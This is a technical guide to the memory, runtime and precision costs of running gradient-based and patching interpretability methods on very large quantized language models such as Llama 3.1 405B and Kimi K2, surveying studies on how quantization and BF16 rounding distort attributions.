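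Converting an already quantized model to another quantized format rounds its weights a second time. Kimi K2.6 comes in INT4, and vLLM's *Kimi-K2.6 NVFP4 Example* expands the weights to BF16, saves that copy (about 2 TB) to disk, then quantizes it to NVFP4. The final values differ slightly from the originals because INT4 and NVFP4 space their 16 codes differently.

vLLM's *Kimi-K2 FP8 Example* starts from a BF16 copy of K2 Thinking and compresses it to FP8, except for the routers, the input and output matrices and two of the attention matrices. The result takes almost twice as much memory as the INT4 files without recovering any precision. For K2 Thinking, FP8 is therefore useful only if the researcher's software can't run INT4.

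### How a gradient passes through a frozen 4-bit layer

A quantized linear layer stores codes C and scales s. Its forward pass multiplies them to get the approximate weights and then works like any other linear layer:

Ŵ = s ⊙ C

y = Ŵ·x

The activation gradient uses the same approximate weights:

g_x = Ŵᵀ·g_y

The weights are rounded before the run and stay frozen, so Ŵ is a constant and attribution doesn't need the derivative of the rounding. Apart from ordinary rounding error in the arithmetic, g_x is therefore the exact gradient of the quantized model, though not of the model before quantization. Quantization-aware training is harder because it updates the weights and so has to differentiate through the rounding. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its code unchanged, so that derivative is zero almost everywhere, and training has to substitute an artificial one.

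QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this approach for fine-tuning. It freezes the main weights in NF4 and trains two small 16-bit matrices, A and B, beside each one:

y = Ŵ·x + B·A·x

Training these adapters in early layers requires backpropagating through Ŵ in every later layer, as in an attribution run.

Backpropagating through 4-bit weights now works on much larger models. LMSYS (2026) describes LoRA reinforcement learning on Kimi K3's original MXFP4 files, with the trainer and the inference server sharing the same GPUs. In 12 hours, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 43.3% to 76.7%.

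### What dequantization costs

Expanding one of Llama's feed-forward matrices to BF16 takes 16,384 × 53,248 × 2 bytes = 1.74 GB. If the software expands one matrix at a time and frees it after use, this is the only extra memory it needs. Fused kernels need less, because they expand small tiles inside the GPU's processors and never write the full matrix to memory.

A simple implementation can lose all the memory saved by quantization when it has to support a backward pass. If the layer expands its 4-bit weights to BF16 and passes them to PyTorch's ordinary linear function, automatic differentiation keeps the expanded matrix to compute g_x later. This happens in every recorded layer, so by the end of the forward pass memory holds nearly all 812 GB of BF16 weights as well as the 4-bit ones. The run then fails for lack of memory, even though the model loaded correctly and forward-only runs worked.

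Two methods avoid keeping all the expanded weights in memory for the backward pass. A custom backward function can save only the codes and scales, then expand them again during the backward pass. Activation checkpointing also works if each checkpointed segment includes the expansion, because PyTorch then keeps the expanded weights of only one segment at a time. With one Llama layer per segment, the expanded weights take 6.4 GB.

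The workspace for an MoE layer depends on how many experts the software expands together.

| Expanded to BF16 at once, Kimi K2 | Memory |
|---|---|
| One expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 × 2 bytes | 88 MB |
| 48 experts, one GPU's share under eight-way expert parallelism | 4.2 GB |
| All 384 routed experts of a layer | 34 GB |

Expansion also takes time. For a whole K2 layer, an H200 reads 9.5 GB of compressed experts, writes 34 GB of expanded weights and reads them back for the multiplication. At 4.8 TB/s this takes 16 milliseconds, or about one second for the 60 MoE layers if the GPUs work one after another. The multiplications for a standard prompt take 0.3 seconds. In a Llama layer, expansion takes 3 milliseconds and the multiplications take 26, so the slowdown is small. Batching more prompts helps K2 most, because the software expands the weights once per pass regardless of the number of tokens.

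### Which software can run the backward pass

Researchers usually use the bitsandbytes library with Hugging Face Transformers for 8-bit and NF4 weights. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) used this combination on models with up to 7 billion parameters to compute integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients over a series of inputs. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) calculated gradients through NF4 weights in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4.

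MoE models need specialized kernels because their experts run together as one large operation. Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, has LoRA and QLoRA kernels that support gpt-oss, Qwen3, GLM, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, according to danielhanchen's *Train MoE models 12x faster with 30% less memory!*. Companies that train in low precision often write their own kernels. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* mentions kernels for NVFP4 and MXFP8, an 8-bit format with block scales. Training kernels like these may also round activations and gradients to save time, so it is worth checking whether they do before using them for attribution.

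Inference servers have the widest choice of low-bit kernels but, as with their communication code, generally no backward versions. When software can't use a format, it may fail in several ways:

- The loader or the backward pass stops with an error. This is the easiest case to notice.
- The loader expands all the weights to BF16. Kimi K2 then takes about 2 TB instead of 594 GB. A smaller model may still fit, so the only sign is that it uses three or four times the expected memory.
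- The kernel writes its result to a new tensor that has no connection to the graph. The backward pass may still finish, because the residual stream carries a gradient around the attention or feed-forward block. The gradient looks plausible but leaves out everything that should have passed through the block.

The third failure is the most dangerous for attribution. To detect it, a script can pass an input with `requires_grad` set through a single quantized layer and check that the output also has the flag. It can then backpropagate a random vector g and compare the input's gradient with Ŵᵀ·g, where Ŵ is the weight matrix dequantized separately. The test takes seconds and also catches errors in the handling of scale factors.

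### Workshop Labs and Kimi K2 Thinking

Open weights and a known method don't guarantee that existing software will work. On Hacker News, addiefoote8, who worked on Workshop Labs' attempt to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, wrote that the team found Hugging Face's code would be messy to adapt. The team switched to PrimeRL, a training framework, added its own implementation of the Kimi model and checked it against Moonshot's hosted version.

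The first version used FSDP and trained at 125 tokens per second on eight H200s. According to addiefoote8, FSDP isn't ideal for MoE models when memory is limited. FSDP normally gathers all 384 experts of a layer on every GPU, so over a full pass each GPU receives about 520 GB of compressed weights or 1,800 GB of expanded ones, mostly for experts that process only a few tokens.

Workshop Labs then added expert parallelism, which keeps the experts in place and moves the tokens instead. Together with several further optimizations, this raised the speed to 6,660 tokens per second on the same kind of server, 53 times the original, and cut the time for a standard prompt from 16 seconds to 0.3. The original speed would have been fast enough for an attribution run on a hundred prompts, which would take 27 minutes. Getting a correct backward pass is the harder part, and Workshop Labs' practice of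 comparing the new code with a trusted implementation is worth copying.

### Which findings survive quantization

None of the studies cited here reports measuring internal effects in a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and most used models below 10 billion. The closest evidence is from Feng and Bertoncini, who compared the output probabilities of two inference versions of Kimi K3, one in MXFP4 and one in BF16, with those of a BF16 training copy. Both versions differed from the training copy by about the same amount.

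They suggest this is because only 47% of the parameters K3 uses per token are in low precision, compared with about 97% in GLM 5.2 and 5.3. The result also may not apply to models compressed after training, since Moonshot released K3 in MXFP4. Even when the outputs are similar, the internals may differ.

In smaller models, directions that summarize many examples change little under quantization. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors from the 16-bit, INT8 and NF4 versions of each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the quantized models' vectors with the 16-bit ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The INT8 vectors had similarities of 0.989 to 0.998, and the NF4 vectors had similarities of 0.945 (an angle of 19 degrees) to 0.990.

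Quantization can change the model itself more than it changes the steering vector. Before any steering, NF4 lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5%. The other three models lost between two and five percentage points.

Bhandari and Wade didn't test whether a vector from the 16-bit model works in the quantized one. Makarov tested this in *One Vector or Many?* (2026) for steering maps that reduce toxic output in two 2-billion-parameter models. Maps fitted at full precision did not perform significantly worse on the NF4 models than maps refitted on those models. Researchers may therefore be able to reuse a direction they found at 16 bits, though testing it on the quantized model takes little compute.

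A probe can learn to detect the precision of the weights instead of the concept if its positive examples were captured at one precision and its negative examples at another. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) used a linear classifier on the last token's residual stream to tell whether a model ran with 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights. The classifier's accuracy was at chance at the embedding layer, which was not quantized, and close to 100% right after the first quantized layer. All the training and test data for a probe should therefore come from the same version of the model.

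Quantization disrupts individual features more than broad directions. Duan applied fixed sparse autoencoders to activations from full-precision and quantized versions of two models, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Features surviving in Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
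|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before quantization, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed. The 4-bit results probably overstate the damage from current formats, because Duan used one scale for each row of weights, while current formats use one for every 16 to 64 weights. Features with strong peak activations survived most often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter survived, compared with 5% of the weakest quarter.

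A direction that survives quantization doesn't guarantee the same behavior either. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model told to prefer pandas. The trained model named the panda as its favorite animal about 55% of the time, versus 17% for controls. Quantizing it to 4 bits with HQQ raised this to 64%, while NF4 lowered it to 29%, although the two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size. Under HQQ, the internal direction for the preference kept up to 98% of its strength, so the change was hard to detect from the activations. Models trained on text that openly praised pandas stayed near 51% under both methods, which suggests that the instability depends on how a model acquired the trait.

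There is less evidence on how quantization affects attributions. Singh and Sajjad counted the neurons with the highest integrated-gradient scores in three layers of each model. NF4 reduced the count from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but raised it from 966 to 1,104 in the smaller Phi-2. They didn't report whether the same neurons scored highest after quantization, which matters more for attribution. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantization made feature attributions less faithful on average, especially in smaller models, but those attributions came from prompting the models, not from gradients.

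### Small differences between large activations

Patching depends on the difference between two runs, which can be much smaller than the activations. Between 64 and 128, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If a residual-stream entry should be 100.0 in one run and 100.2 in the other, both are stored as 100.0 and the difference disappears. If the second value should be 100.3, it is stored as 100.5, and the difference grows from 0.3 to 0.5. Converting both captures to FP32 before subtracting avoids further rounding but can't restore the lost digits.

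Rounding can erase small contributions when a head adds its output to the residual stream. In BF16, a contribution smaller than 1/512 of the existing entry is always lost. In FP8 with 3 fraction bits, the limit is 1/32. Capturing the head's output before the addition preserves the small value for analysis, but later layers still receive the rounded sum.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, measured how much low precision can reduce the accuracy of an automated method that patches one connection at a time to find the circuit, or set of components, behind a behavior. On one task in GPT-2, they scored how well the method separated connections in the known circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The score was 0.98 at full precision but 0.53 when they rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. It was 0.96 when they kept only the head under study in FP32,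 with the other heads at 8 bits and the rest of the model in BF16.

For patching, weight-only quantization has the advantage of leaving activations in 16 bits. This avoids the coarsest rounding, although the BF16 limits above still apply.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as (a′ − a)·g, where a and a′ are the activations in the two runs and g is the activation gradient. Errors in either factor therefore affect the estimate. Treating the model as linear between a and a′ adds another error, which higher numerical precision can't remove. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of this error to the curvature of the score. Comparing a few estimates with the effects of real patches at the same precision shows how large this error is.

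### Rounding error in gradients

Lee found that BF16 can make gradients in early layers unusable even without quantization. The study compared BF16 and FP32 gradients for LoRA matrices in the lowest layers of several models.

| Model | Prompt | Cosine similarity in the lowest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | text, 200–350 tokens | median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4 12B | text, about 730 tokens | median 0.48 |
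| Gemma-4 12B | text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.47 to 0.36, median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4 31B | text, about 2,170 tokens | −0.41 to 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | images and text, 2,400–3,600 tokens | 0.67 to 0.93 |

On the long prompts, which are about the length of the standard prompt, the BF16 gradient in Gemma's lowest layers had almost no relation to the FP32 one. In the upper third of the model, the similarity was at least 0.96. The problem also occurs outside LoRA. On image prompts, the gradients of the layer outputs agreed well down to layer 21 of 48, but the similarity fell to 0.2 by layer 17. The 31B tests used the same NF4 weights for both precisions and changed only the arithmetic, so quantization doesn't cause the problem.

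The error comes from the forward pass. BF16 activations differed from FP32 ones by about 1% per token, and some layers strongly amplified these differences in the backward pass. When Lee ran the backward pass in FP32 on BF16 activations, the result matched the BF16 gradient almost exactly, so switching only the backward pass to FP32 doesn't help.

Lee's fix for training is to stop the gradient from passing through three feed-forward blocks at image tokens. The resulting gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.35 with the standard FP32 gradient, so it is unsuitable for attributing the original score. Nobody knows why Qwen was much less affected, and nobody has reported the same test for Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K2.

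### Checking the effect of precision

A smaller model from the same family is the easiest place to measure these errors. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB in FP32 and fits on one GPU. The prompts should be as long as those in the main experiment, because short ones can hide the problem. Four runs separate the two sources of error:

| Weights | Arithmetic | What a comparison with the first run measures |
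|---|---|---|
| original | FP32 | the reference |
| original | BF16 | rounding of activations and gradients |
| 4-bit, expanded | FP32 | rounding of weights |
| 4-bit, expanded | BF16 | both together, as in the main experiment |

For a model trained for 4-bit weights, the expanded weights are the original weights, so only the last two runs apply and the FP32 run becomes the reference.

The comparison should use the final attribution scores, layer by layer. Cosine similarity measures overall agreement, and the overlap between the top 20 or 50 components shows whether the conclusions would change. Running the reference twice shows how much the scores vary when precision stays the same.

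The FP32 reference also needs testing. Lee multiplied every entry of each layer's output by 1 + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At σ = 10⁻⁶, about ten times FP32's rounding error, the gradients had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. If noise this small changes the scores, FP32 isn't precise enough to serve as a reference. Individual operations can be checked against FP64 instead. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) does this for attention gradients, starting from the same BF16 inputs so that only calculation errors remain.

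A smaller model may not have the same sensitive layers as the large one, so it is worth also testing part of the large model. Five layers of Llama 3.1 405B take 64 GB in FP32, and their saved tensors for the standard prompt take another 9 GB, so both fit on one H200. The script captures the input to the five layers during a normal run, then runs the layers on that input in both precisions. As in one of Lee's experiments, it backpropagates the same fixed vector from the top of the block each time and compares the gradients at the bottom. A further run adds 1% noise to the input to imitate the errors that build up in earlier layers.

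The test should cover several depths. In Gemma-4 12B, using BF16 activations only in layers 19 to 21 reduced the similarity to 0.07, while using them only in layers 12 to 14 left it at 0.99.

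## What each attribution method adds to the budget

Attribution methods differ in how many passes they make and in whether those passes need saved tensors. For Llama 3.1 405B and the standard prompt, the BF16 weights take 812 GB and the saved tensors of one backward pass take 117 GB, or 9.4 GB with every layer checkpointed. The times below are calculated for eight H200s sharing the work evenly. A forward pass then takes 0.4 seconds, and a backward pass with frozen weights takes about as long.

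### Activation patching

Patching experiments compare two prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the model has to name the country a city is in, and the city is Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. The script runs one prompt and stores its activations, then runs the other once for every patch, so the number of passes depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

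| Each patch replaces | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one head, at all positions | 126 × 128 = 16,128 | 1.8 hours |
| the residual stream at one layer and position | 126 × 2,048 = 258,048 | 29 hours |
| one neuron, at all positions | 126 × 53,248 = 6.7 million | 31 days |
| one head at one position | 33 million | 153 days |
| one neuron at one position | 13.7 billion | 174 years |

Patching uses little memory. Storing the residual stream or the head outputs at every layer takes 8.5 GB. Each patch in a batch needs its own copy of the prompt, which adds about 0.72 GB for the residual stream and the three wide feed-forward vectors of the running layer. A batch of 32 patches therefore adds 23 GB.

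For the standard prompt, batching uses this memory without saving time. By the same calculation as for streamed weights, an H200 that reads 16-bit weights from its own memory is fully busy from about 500 trillion / 4.8 trillion ≈ 104 tokens, so 32 standard prompts take about 32 times as long as one. Batching does save time for prompts of a few dozen tokens. For long prompts, skipping the layers below the patch, which the patch can't affect, saves more time. The script stores the unpatched run's residual stream at every layer, which takes another 8.5 GB, and starts each patched run at the patched layer. If the patches are spread evenly over the layers, this halves the total time.

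### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches by multiplying activation differences by activation gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt to estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt to estimate the effect of inserting a corrupted one. Both versions need the same amount of memory.

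The obvious script keeps the clean activations, the corrupted activations and the gradients until the end. For the residual stream at every layer of Llama, that takes

3 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 12.4 MB per token

or 25 GB for the standard prompt, in addition to the saved tensors. The script can avoid most of this by computing each score as soon as its gradient arrives:

1. It runs the first prompt without gradients and stores the activations.
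2. It runs the second prompt with gradients. At each layer, a hook overwrites the stored activation with the difference between the two runs.
3. During the backward pass, another hook multiplies the difference by the gradient, adds up the products over the width and saves one number per token. It then deletes the difference.

This stores 8.5 GB of differences at its peak and leaves 1 MB of scores. Storing the differences in BF16 loses little precision, because BF16 can represent the difference between two BF16 values without rounding if they are within a factor of two of each other. With checkpointing, the hook in step 2 runs twice, so it has to skip the subtraction the second time.

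The total for Llama is 812 + 117 + 8.5 = 938 GB, or 830 GB with every layer checkpointed. The three passes take 1.2 seconds. Scoring neurons needs 27.5 GB of differences instead of 8.5 GB. Storing a score for every neuron at every position takes 55 GB in FP32, but summing the absolute scores over positions reduces this to 27 MB.

Kramár and colleagues run real patches only on the sites with the highest estimates. A thousand patches take about seven minutes on Llama. Patching identifies sites that scored too high, but it misses any site that wrongly scored near zero, because that site is never patched.

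Nanda found that the approximation worked decently for small activations such as head outputs and badly for large ones such as the residual stream. Some of the error comes from the norm, whose scale depends on its input, so Nanda suggested treating that scale as a constant in the backward pass. In a toy calculation by Kramár and colleagues, this helped when the two activations pointed in very different directions and mostly hurt when they were close. Treating the scale as a constant also removes 16.9 GB of saved tensors for Llama, because the backward pass no longer needs the norm's input.

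### What AtP* fixes, and at what cost

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important sites. They call their corrected method AtP*.

The first failure comes from saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the query barely moves the proportions, so the gradient is close to zero. A full patch may still move the attention to another token. The fix is to calculate the new attention proportions exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

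estimate = (p′ − p) · ∂s/∂p

Here p is the row of proportions for one query and p′ is the same row after the patch. Patching a key is harder because it affects the rows of all later queries, and recomputing every row for every key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one key changes only one score in each row, so the other proportions all scale by the same factor. The corrections for all queries and keys together then require less computation than two forward passes.

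The correction uses the attention proportions, which take 135 GB if the software saves them at every layer. A backward hook can instead compute the proportions and their gradients one layer at a time. Each head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the derivative with respect to a proportion is the dot product of the output's gradient and the matching value vector. For Llama, this takes 9.0 GB for the first prompt's queries and keys and about 3.2 GB of workspace, or less if the hook handles a few heads at a time.

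The second failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the score nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can then make the estimate far too small. In two of the neurons that the original method missed, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer. Each time it blocks the gradient through a different layer's contribution to the residual stream, which breaks up the cancellation. For a model with L layers, the score is

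1/(L − 1) × Σ over ℓ of |(a′ − a) · g_ℓ|

where g_ℓ is the gradient with layer ℓ blocked. Llama needs 126 backward passes from a single forward pass, which take about 50 seconds. Above the blocked layer, the gradient is the same as in an ordinary backward pass, so reusing that part cuts the work to (L + 1)/2 = 63.5 passes, or 25 seconds.

GradDrop needs little extra storage for its scores, which it keeps as a running sum, but the 117 GB of saved tensors must stay in memory until the last pass. Ordinary checkpointing would repeat the recomputation in all 126 passes. A script can instead recompute only once per layer by working from the top layer down, rerunning each layer from its stored input and backpropagating the gradients for all 126 passes through it before moving to the next. These gradients take up to 126 × 67 MB = 8.5 GB.

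Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention components, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. The researchers recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For a set of pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons, which avoids the extra computation that GradDrop requires.

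*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a different correction, which adds the curvature of the score along the direction of the patch:

estimate = g·δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is the activation difference and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Correcting a component takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The correction also requires PyTorch to record a graph of the backward pass, which takes memory beyond the usual saved tensors, and fused attention code often doesn't support second derivatives. Actually patching the same component needs one forward pass and no graph, so on a 405-billion-parameter model, checking a shortlist by patching takes less compute and memory than correcting it.

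### Integrated gradients

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of integrated gradients that mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, runs each mixture forward and backward, and multiplies the average gradient by the activation difference. This helps when the gradient at one end is zero, and *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives that problem as the reason for the method.

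The steps are independent, so the script can run them one after another at constant memory. It doesn't need to store the average gradient either, because

(a′ − a) · (g_1 + … + g_m)/m = ((a′ − a)·g_1 + … + (a′ − a)·g_m)/m

The hook from attribution patching can add each step's score to a running total. The differences have to stay in memory until the last step, but the peak is the same as for attribution patching. On Llama, 20 steps take 22 forward passes, including two to get the differences, and 20 backward passes. These passes take 17 seconds in total, and checkpointing adds 8 seconds.

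Running all 20 steps as one batch raises the memory for saved tensors to 2.3 TB. Checkpointing every layer reduces this to 188 GB, which fits on eight H200s, but the batch is no faster than running the steps separately, for the same reason as in activation patching.

These figures assume that all components share the same mixed inputs. Some versions instead move one component's activation at a time from its old value to its new one, which takes a separate set of runs for each component. For Llama's 16,128 heads and 20 steps, this takes three days, while patching every head exactly takes 1.8 hours. Separate runs may be why *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a figure of about 25 GPU-days per task for integrated gradients on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

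Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal that follows rules chosen to keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

### Edge attribution

Unlike the methods above, which score components, edge attribution scores the connections (edges) between them, such as the effect of one head's output on a later head's query. Patching each edge separately is slow even in small models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts about 10,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. In *Query Circuits* (2025), finding the circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large took about five hours on an A100 by patching edges, and less than 10 seconds with gradients.

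Llama has far more edges. Each layer has 129 outputs, from 128 heads and the feed-forward block. It has 145 inputs: 128 queries, 8 keys, 8 values and the feed-forward block. With 126 × 125 / 2 = 7,875 pairs of layers, that makes

129 × 145 × 7,875 = 147 million edges

Patching every edge would take almost two years. The gradient version needs the same three passes as attribution patching and scores each edge by multiplying the difference in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

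Both vectors have the full width of the residual stream, and this is where memory runs out. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, defines a head's output in this form, after the projection to the model's width. Storing every output that way takes

129 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 533 MB per token

or 1.09 TB for the standard prompt. Keeping the short head outputs from before the projection, as in a forward-only run, and the feed-forward outputs at full width takes 8.3 MB per token, or 17 GB for the prompt.

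The script then scores the edges during the backward pass. When the gradient reaches a layer, the script takes the stored head outputs of one earlier layer at a time, expands them to full width, calculates their dot products with the gradients at the current layer's inputs, and discards the expanded copies. One expanded layer takes 8.6 GB and the gradients take 9.7 GB, but processing a few heads at a time reduces both. The expansion and dot products together take about 11 times as many operations as a forward pass, or roughly 5 seconds. The scores, summed over positions, take 0.6 GB.

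Storing a score for every edge between single neurons is impractical. Llama has 22 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, so two-byte scores would take 45 TB. Kramár and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest estimates. They also leave GradDrop out of the edge version of their method, because scoring edges separately already shows effects that cancel in a component's total.

### Attribution graphs

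An attribution graph traces how individual features influence each other on one prompt. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs.

The *circuit-tracer* library fixes the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values for the prompt and blocks the gradient through the feed-forward blocks. The remaining computation is linear, so one backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on it. Each target needs its own backward pass. According to the PyPI page for version 0.5.0, the defaults allow up to 7,500 features and 10 output tokens, and the library runs 256 backward passes at a time.

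All 7,510 passes share one retained graph, so ordinary checkpointing works as poorly here as it does for GradDrop. The graph is linear, however, so it needs fewer saved tensors. With efficient attention code, these are only the queries, keys, values and attention outputs, which take 18 GB for Llama instead of 117 GB. Each backward pass also takes little compute because it uses only the value and output matrices, about 9% of the weights. Based on that share, all the passes together take at most about five minutes.

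At the default batch size of 256, the software holds 256 copies of the residual stream's gradient, which take 17 GB for the standard prompt. If it builds the batch by repeating the prompt, the saved tensors also grow 256-fold, to 4.6 TB. The default therefore suits short prompts and small models.

The transcoders themselves are a bigger problem. The PyPI page gives an example for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with about 262,000 features per layer. At that size, Llama would need

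126 × 2 × 262,144 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 2.2 TB

where the first 2 counts an encoder, which detects the features, and a decoder, which turns them back into an output. This comes on top of the model's own 812 GB. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to every later layer as well, would need 8,001 decoders instead of 126 and take about 70 TB.

Few of these weights have to be on the GPU at once. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk by default and load them when needed, so memory use is close to that of the model alone. The newer package has options to load encoders and decoders lazily and to offload to CPU memory or disk. For Llama, one layer's encoder takes 8.6 GB, and reading all 126 from CPU memory over PCIe Gen5 takes 17 seconds. Only the decoder rows for active features have to be loaded. With 100 active features per token in each layer, a 50-token prompt needs at most 164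 MB of decoder rows per layer.

The graph itself takes more memory for longer prompts. Under the same assumption, the standard prompt has 26 million active features. A table of their effects on just 7,510 targets would take 775 GB in FP32, compared with 19 GB for the 50-token prompt. Hanna and colleagues warn that this table becomes "prohibitively large" as prompts get longer.

The library is still far from the 405-billion-parameter scale. The 2025 paper reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters and assumes the model fits on one GPU. The largest model with transcoders on the PyPI page is Gemma 3 27B, which requires the NNsight version of the library. The page describes this version as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The PyPI release comes from a different code repository than the paper's, so its options may differ.

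### The methods side by side

The table lists the calculated memory beyond the weights for Llama on the standard prompt, excluding workspace. Gradient-based methods score the residual stream unless noted otherwise in the row.

| Method | Passes | Memory | With every layer checkpointed | Time without checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, all heads | 16,128 forward | 8.5 GB | no saved tensors | 1.8 hours |
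| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 126 GB | 18 GB | 1.2 s |
| with GradDrop | 2 forward, 126 backward | 126 GB | 26 GB, one layer at a time | 26–51 s |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 22 forward, 20 backward | 126 GB | 18 GB | 17 s |
| Edge attribution, heads and blocks | 2 forward, 1 backward | 134 GB | 26 GB | about 6 s |

### Methods that avoid saved tensors

Some methods need no backward pass, so they can also run on inference servers and with low-bit kernels that don't support one. None of the studies cited here tests the first two methods below on a model with more than 100 billion parameters, so their memory requirements are derived from the mathematics alone.

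Forward-mode differentiation computes a derivative alongside each activation during the forward pass. For a linear layer y = W·x, the derivative of y is W times the derivative of x, so each layer does about twice the work. Memory roughly doubles for the layer in progress but doesn't accumulate across layers, because each layer discards its results. Each pass covers only one change, such as one patch. On Llama that pass takes 0.8 seconds, while running the model with the patch takes 0.4 seconds and gives the true effect. Forward mode is more useful for measuring how a tiny change in one direction affects many outputs, since a single pass gives the effect on every logit and every later activation. Fused attention code may not support forward mode.

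Finite differences estimate the same derivative from two ordinary forward passes:

(s(a + ε·δ) − s(a)) / ε

A finite difference with ε = 1 and δ = a′ − a is activation patching. A smaller ε approximates the gradient more closely, but BF16 rounding soon hides its effect. For example, BF16 rounds away a change of 0.01 in a logit of 20. Finite differences are therefore useful for spot-checking a few gradients, preferably in FP32, but poorly suited to scoring many sites.

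Patching many sites at once reduces the number of forward passes. In the subsampling method that Kramár and colleagues tested, each pass patches a random 1% or 3% of all sites. A site's score is the average effect of the passes that included it minus the average effect of those that didn't. Four thousand passes would take 27 minutes on Llama. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. Attribution patching found the important sites with less computation, but Kramár and colleagues suggest grouped patching for whole layers, where attribution patching's linear approximation is less reliable. They also use subsampling to put an upper limit on the effect of anything that AtP* missed.

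*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023) scores input tokens by weakening the attention they receive. It takes one token at a time, multiplies the attention scores for that token by 0.1 in every head and layer before the softmax, and measures how much worse the model predicts the target text. Multiplying the token's key by 0.1 has the same effect, so a hook on the keys can do this without storing any attention probabilities. The multiplication moves scores toward zero, however, so a token with a negative score can receive more attention instead of less.

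On a single 80 GB GPU, AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass, while a gradient-based method used more than twice as much and failed on larger models and longer inputs. Deiseroth and colleagues ran AtMan on models of up to 30 billion parameters. On a question-answering test with a 6-billion-parameter model, its average precision was 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for the best gradient method. In a typical image task, AtMan took about ten times as long. On Llama, scoring each token of the standard prompt separately would take 2,048 passes, or 14 minutes, while scoring blocks of 64 tokens would take 32 passes, or 13 seconds. AtMan doesn't score heads, neurons or layers, so it can replace gradients only for finding which parts of the prompt mattered.

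*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which appears as *Dual Path Attribution* in the conference abstract, starts from the output direction of the target token and carries it backward through a linearized version of the model. The method needs one forward and one backward pass and no corrupted prompt, so it doesn't store activation differences.

Jantsch and colleagues' method is faster than activation patching but uses slightly more memory. On Llama 3.1 8B and a set of longer prompts, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, and its peak memory was 17.5 GB, compared with 15.6 GB. They list the need to cache activations among its limitations. The algorithm caches the attention proportions, which would take 135 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and the standard prompt, more than all the saved tensors of an ordinary backward pass.

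The scores agreed fairly well with real patches. Across the 1,024 heads of the 8B model, the correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. But the method explains a single logit, so it can miss components that work by suppressing competing answers, and it may be less accurate where components interact strongly.

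## Fitting an experiment to given hardware and finding what went wrong

Attribution patching with Llama 3.1 405B needs 938 GB for one standard prompt, or 830 GB with every layer checkpointed. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, but the run can still fail if one GPU gets too large a share or if the software stores tensors that the plan left out. A few quick tests find most of these problems before the full run.

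### The procedure

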